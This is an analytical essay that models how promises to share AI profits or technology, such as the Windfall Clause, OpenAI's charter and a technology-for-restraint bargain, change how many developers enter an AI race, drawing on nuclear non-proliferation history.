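Suppose ten organisations could build advanced AI. The pot is 100, entry costs 5, and entrants compete in a lottery contest. If the winner keeps everything, four enter, like the four architectural practices that faced the same pot and entry cost. Now suppose the winner keeps only 70 and pays out the other 30.

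If the developers that entered share the 30 equally, seven enter, again as with the architects.

If all ten developers share the 30 equally, each receives 3 whether or not it enters, so its decision depends only on the contest for the 70. Each of *n* entrants gains 70/*n*² after paying for its effort, which is 7.78 with three entrants and 4.38 with four. Three developers enter, because a fourth would not recover its entry cost.

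Suppose only the developers that stay out share the 30. A third entrant would gain 7.78 minus the entry cost, or 2.78. If it stayed out, it would be one of eight developers sharing the 30 and would receive 3.75, so it stays out. A second entrant gains 12.5 after the entry cost, far more than the 3.33 it would receive for staying out, so two developers enter.

| Who shares the 30 | Entrants | Total effort | Gain of each entrant, after the entry cost | Payment to each developer that stays out |
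|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the winner keeps 100) | 4 | 75 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Developers that enter | 7 | 60 | 0.71 | 0 |
| All ten | 3 | 46.7 | 5.78 | 3 |
| Developers that stay out | 2 | 35 | 12.50 | 3.75 |

The smaller first prize reduces the number of entrants from four to three, and would do so even if the winner destroyed the 30 instead of sharing it. Paying developers to stay out reduces the number to two. Each of those two gains ten times what it would under winner-take-all, because it has only one rival.

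The calculation assumes that the developers are identical, care only about money, know how many others have entered and fully believe the promise. It also assumes that the 30 comes out of the first prize. If a government supplied the 30 instead and the winner kept 100, eight developers would enter if the 30 were shared among entrants, four if it were shared among all ten developers, and three if it were shared only among those who stayed out.

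Paying developers to stay out also raises a practical problem, because somebody has to decide which organisations could have entered. Suppose any organisation can qualify by spending 1, perhaps on a small research team. Organisations would keep qualifying until about thirty shared the 30, at 1 each. Staying out would then be worth less than the 2.78 that a third developer gains by entering, so the third would enter after all.

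### Promises to everyone

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies commit to donating part of any extremely large profits, and make that commitment before any company has a serious prospect of earning them. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harm from the AI that produced the profits. The amount would depend on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profits within its band.

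| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, would donate about $488 billion that year, slightly less than 10% of its profits. Divided equally among today's 8 billion people, that is about $60 each. A developer that loses the race gets no more from the clause than one that never entered. The clause therefore resembles the case in which all ten developers share the money, and it can affect entry only by shrinking first prize.

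In the ten-developer example, cutting first prize by 10% would not keep a fourth developer out, since it would still gain 5.6 by entering. The fourth drops out only if first prize falls by more than 20%. By this report's own calculation, the clause would take that much only from a company whose profits exceeded about 11% of gross world product.

Developers that refuse to sign could have a larger effect. Suppose the four entrants have promised to give up 30% of the prize, and the other six developers have promised nothing. First prize is then worth 70 to each signatory and 100 to a newcomer, so the newcomer has a reason to try harder. A fifth developer would expect to gain 16.3 before the entry cost, compared with 4 without the pledge. It would enter, and so would three more, after which the signatories would do best to make no effort. Even a 10% pledge would raise the fifth developer's expected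 gain to 7, which is still enough for it to enter.

O'Keefe and colleagues anticipate this danger. They want signatories to stay competitive so that they don't lose the market to companies that never signed. The low rates serve that purpose, but they also leave less to share. A tax would bind every company in a country, and they accept that it might be better overall. They prefer the clause partly because only individual companies have to agree to it, and partly because it could send money abroad, which they think could reduce hostile competition between countries for AI's benefits.

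OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) cites press reports that OpenAI planned to drop the cap to attract investors. If so, the smaller first prize made it harder to raise money, as expected from the calculation. OpenAI later announced that the nonprofit would hold shares in the company worth more than $100 billion. That money is for charity, so it gives rivals no particular reason to compete or to stop.

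Dennis and colleagues also describe a public fund that would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. Such a fund would pay everyone without reducing the first prize. If it bought newly issued shares, it might even increase entry by supplying developers with capital.

### Stepping aside for a rival

OpenAI's charter makes a different kind of promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", though the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

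This promise rewards the leader, so it is almost the reverse of a consolation prize, but it could still encourage a newcomer that hoped to lead. If one of the four entrants in the example were certain to drop out, a fifth developer would face only three rivals and expect 6.25 instead of 4, so it would enter. In practice the encouragement is probably slight, because a newcomer would benefit only if it got close to AGI and OpenAI agreed that it shared OpenAI's values.

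OpenAI has also become less clear about whether its promise to step aside still stands. The charter was still on its website in June 2026, but the principles it published that April do not mention stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The campaign group Not For Private Gain's *November update* compares several legal structures for the company. Under one, the company would lose the commitment by default, and under another it would keep it with the rest of the charter. A developer deciding whether to enter could hardly rely on the promise.

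### Access in exchange for restraint

Proposals aimed at governments come closest to rewarding developers for staying out. Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of the Windfall Clause paper, set out one, "Chips for Peace", in Lawfare. Participating states would regulate their own frontier developers, coordinate to stop dangerous AI from spreading, and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out.

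*Governing dual-use technologies*, a 2024 set of case studies, found that security agreements often offer states clear benefits for joining and remaining. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources could persuade states behind the frontier to sign a treaty. It also discusses a certification scheme whose members would restrict trade in AI products with states outside it, which would make membership more attractive and staying outside less profitable.

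Other proposals would limit entry directly by putting advanced AI research under an international monopoly, as the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch Plans of 1946 would have done for atomic energy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that these proposals face some of the obstacles that have long hampered international control of atomic energy, and that joint research on AI safety is more likely to succeed.

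Dennis and colleagues describe how sharing AI's benefits could either discourage or encourage entry. A leading state could promise other countries money and useful technology, which would make losing the race less bad for them. If they believed the promise, they might gain more by cutting their own AI investment than by entering an uncertain winner-take-all race. But sharing particular AI technologies could bring a trailing state close enough to the leader that it joins a race it would otherwise have avoided. Dennis and colleagues also warn that more developers at the frontier could increase the pressure to skimp on safety testing, although some supporters of sharing want more developers, particularly in poorer countries.

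The table sorts the proposals by recipient and condition. The last row describes a bargain that Stafford and Trager analyse in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency.

| Proposal | What the recipient gets | Who qualifies | Closest case in the ten-developer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Money or services | Potentially everyone | All ten share |
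| OpenAI's charter | Help from a former rival | A safety-conscious leader | None, because it rewards the leader |
| Chips for Peace | Benefits of safe frontier AI | States that join and follow the rules | Those who stay out share, but only if the rules prevent members from racing |
| Subsidised chips for AI developers | Computing power | Organisations that build AI | Entrants share |
| Stafford and Trager's bargain | Some of the leader's technology | A trailing state that stops its own research | Those who stay out share |

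A safety agreement doesn't necessarily keep anyone out of the race. If a state can join the agreement, follow its safety rules and still build frontier models, the shared benefits help it enter.

### Money or the means to compete

A developer can spend money on anything, but chips, data and know-how are often most useful for building AI. Suppose each of the ten developers receives computing power worth 3 that it can use only to build a frontier model. Entering then costs 2 instead of 5. With first prize still at 70, five developers enter, because a fifth gains 2.8 from the contest and a sixth would gain only 1.9. If each received 3 in cash instead, only three would enter. The same would happen if developers could rent out the chips for their full value, because the chips would then be as good as cash.

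A single resource may not be enough to let a newcomer compete. Dennis and colleagues point out that chips are of limited use without skilled staff, and that training data and algorithms are of limited use without chips. A donor can keep some control by providing computing power through the cloud. The donor can withdraw it later, and the cloud company can check that nobody is using it to train a dangerous model.

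Sharing finished models has a more mixed effect. A country with cheap access to the best models has less need to build its own, but if the weights are published, newcomers can build on them. Access through an online service avoids most of that problem, because the developer can limit how customers modify the model and can cut them off.

American policy shows how hard it is to separate these aims. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, recommended helping Gulf states and others to build secure data centres, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in computing power. In December 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved buyers in China. *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary, argues that the White House hoped to win loyalty to American software by selling hardware, and that this misunderstands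 how AI works. Whether or not the chips win loyalty, they make it easier for the buyers to train models.

Shared technology that helps a trailing state catch up may also make that state less cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. In the model, when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

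### Would the winner keep its word?

Doubt about the promise weakens all of these effects. Suppose the ten developers think the winner is as likely to keep the whole 100 as to pay out 30. On average, they expect a first prize of 85 and a payout of 15. Five then enter if entrants share the payout, four if all ten share it, and three if only those who stay out share it. If nobody believes the promise, four enter in every case.

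The Windfall Clause is easiest to sign when it is least likely to apply. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that signing would cost a company in 2019 about $650 million on average, in 2010 dollars, if it had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. At a 50% chance, the cost rises to about $32 billion, and it would be higher still if the company expected those earnings sooner. A company therefore has the most reason to look for a way out just as the promise becomes valuable to everyone else. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that companies might use accounting tricks or contractual loopholes, or refuse to pay.

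Courts can enforce a company's contracts, but governments face weaker pressure to keep their promises to one another, and their record on foreign aid is poor. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded that target in 2023.

Policies on access to AI can change even faster. In its last days, the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which set terms for exporting advanced chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) explain that the rule was partly meant to give the United States leverage in deals with individual countries. The next administration rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). A government that had given up its own AI project in return for access under such a rule would have gained little from the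 exchange.

Stafford and Trager look for a bargain that each side would keep out of self-interest. In their model, two states gradually build their knowledge of AI through research, and one starts ahead. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race, benefits the winner and harms the loser. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both. Under the bargain, the trailing state stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either cheats, both permanently go back to pursuing their own interests.

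Paying the trailing state in cash often fails in this model. The leader keeps making discoveries while the other state makes none, so the gap grows. Eventually the trailing state is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The trailing state can foresee this, so it would start racing shortly before the payments stopped. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. By the same reasoning, each side expects the other to break the deal sooner and sooner, until neither would agree to it at all. A single large payment also fails, because the recipient can take the money and then race.

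Sharing technology avoids the problem because the trailing state never falls further behind and can always threaten to start racing again. Cash works in some cases, particularly when discoveries are rare enough that the payments would last a long time. Cash fails and sharing technology works when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

Whether states accept the bargain can also depend on the size of the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period. Both accept the bargain if the trailing state is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three behind, the leader sees too little threat to share. High stakes help in this example because they make the leader more afraid of losing. If losing did a quarter as much harm, the leader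 would not share at any gap. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise suggests that states' reasons for signing may depend heavily on how far the leader is ahead of the next country.

If leaders make offers only to rivals that worry them, a rival that is far behind has a reason to catch up before it negotiates. The model assumes two states with a fixed starting gap, so it leaves out this incentive and the possibility that a third state might start a project in the hope of an offer.

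### What civilian nuclear assistance did

Stafford and Trager compare their bargain with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else. Several of them could have built a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers had reason to compromise. The final 1968 text committed members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses.

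About 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with part of this. They cite Fuhrmann, who found that states that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, and Gibbons, who found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to sign. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most of the main suppliers began to help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements.

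However, Stafford and Trager report that studies by Kroenig, by Fuhrmann, and by Brown and Kaplow linked civilian nuclear help to a greater chance that a country would pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The historian Swango disputes that the treaty was ever a trade of technology for restraint, because the United States had not committed to helping members and was willing to help some countries that had not joined. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate about whether the system has done more harm than good.

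Neither set of findings shows what the assistance caused. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for help with reactors, and one that doesn't want a bomb gives up little by signing. Many countries also had an ally with nuclear weapons to protect them. Still, the two sets of findings are compatible with each other and with the ten-developer example, because the same programme can make entry easier by supplying know-how and less attractive by making help conditional on staying out.

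The condition may be harder to enforce for AI. An inspector can easily tell a nuclear power station from a bomb, even though they use related knowledge, but developers can use the same chips for a harmless model and a dangerous one. Stafford and Trager found that some bargains hold even if the leader can't see whether the trailing state is secretly doing research, because that state would still have to pay for the research and an accident might expose it. These bargains work best when transformative AI is far away or accidents are common or severe. A state has much more to gain by cheating if it thinks it is only a few discoveries away from winning the race.

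### States that want their own AI

Money may not be a good substitute for what an entrant wants. The Economic Security Project's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) describes how governments in many countries are building their own cloud computing, datasets and AI models to suit national goals. A government that fears losing access to foreign AI in a crisis cannot buy much security with a share of the winner's profits, especially if the winner is the country it fears.

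Suppose each of the ten developers belongs to a government that values having its own AI at 3, whoever wins the race. This has the same effect as cutting the entry cost from 5 to 2. Seven developers enter if there is no pledge, all ten if entrants share the 30, five if everyone shares it, and three if only those who stay out share it. Paying developers to stay out still reduces entry the most, but now the race shrinks to three developers only with that payment. Developers that valued independence more would need larger payments to stay out.

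Such payments can also make a country more dependent. Dennis and colleagues warn that donors might forbid recipients to develop competing models or require them to use the donor's cloud services. A recipient that had planned around the benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the donor withdrew them. A ban on competing models would keep developers out, so sharing schemes that aim for technological independence will tend to avoid it.

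Rivalry between donors may weaken such conditions further, because a government with two offers of technology can take the one that requires less restraint. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization whose aims would include promoting technology sharing. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that competition between the United States and China already strongly influences who benefits from AI.

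### When entry is expensive

Entry may also cost too much for a plausible share to make a difference. With an entry cost of 5, a promise to share only 6.25 of the pot equally among entrants would bring in a fifth developer. With an entry cost of 20, two developers enter without a pledge, and the winner would have to give up 40 to attract a third. If entry costs more than a third of the pot, no way of dividing the money can cover the costs of three developers. Reducing first prize can still keep a developer out. At an entry cost of 20, splitting 30 among all ten developers, including those who stay out, would leave only one in the race.

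AI developers spend a great deal, but the prize may be large enough to justify it. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 was less than 1% of its market value. This comparison makes entry look more attractive than it is for a newcomer, because Anthropic's value already reflects its success and a newcomer would probably fail. A developer that can raise money because it might win might be sensitive to even a modest change in what it would receive if it lost.
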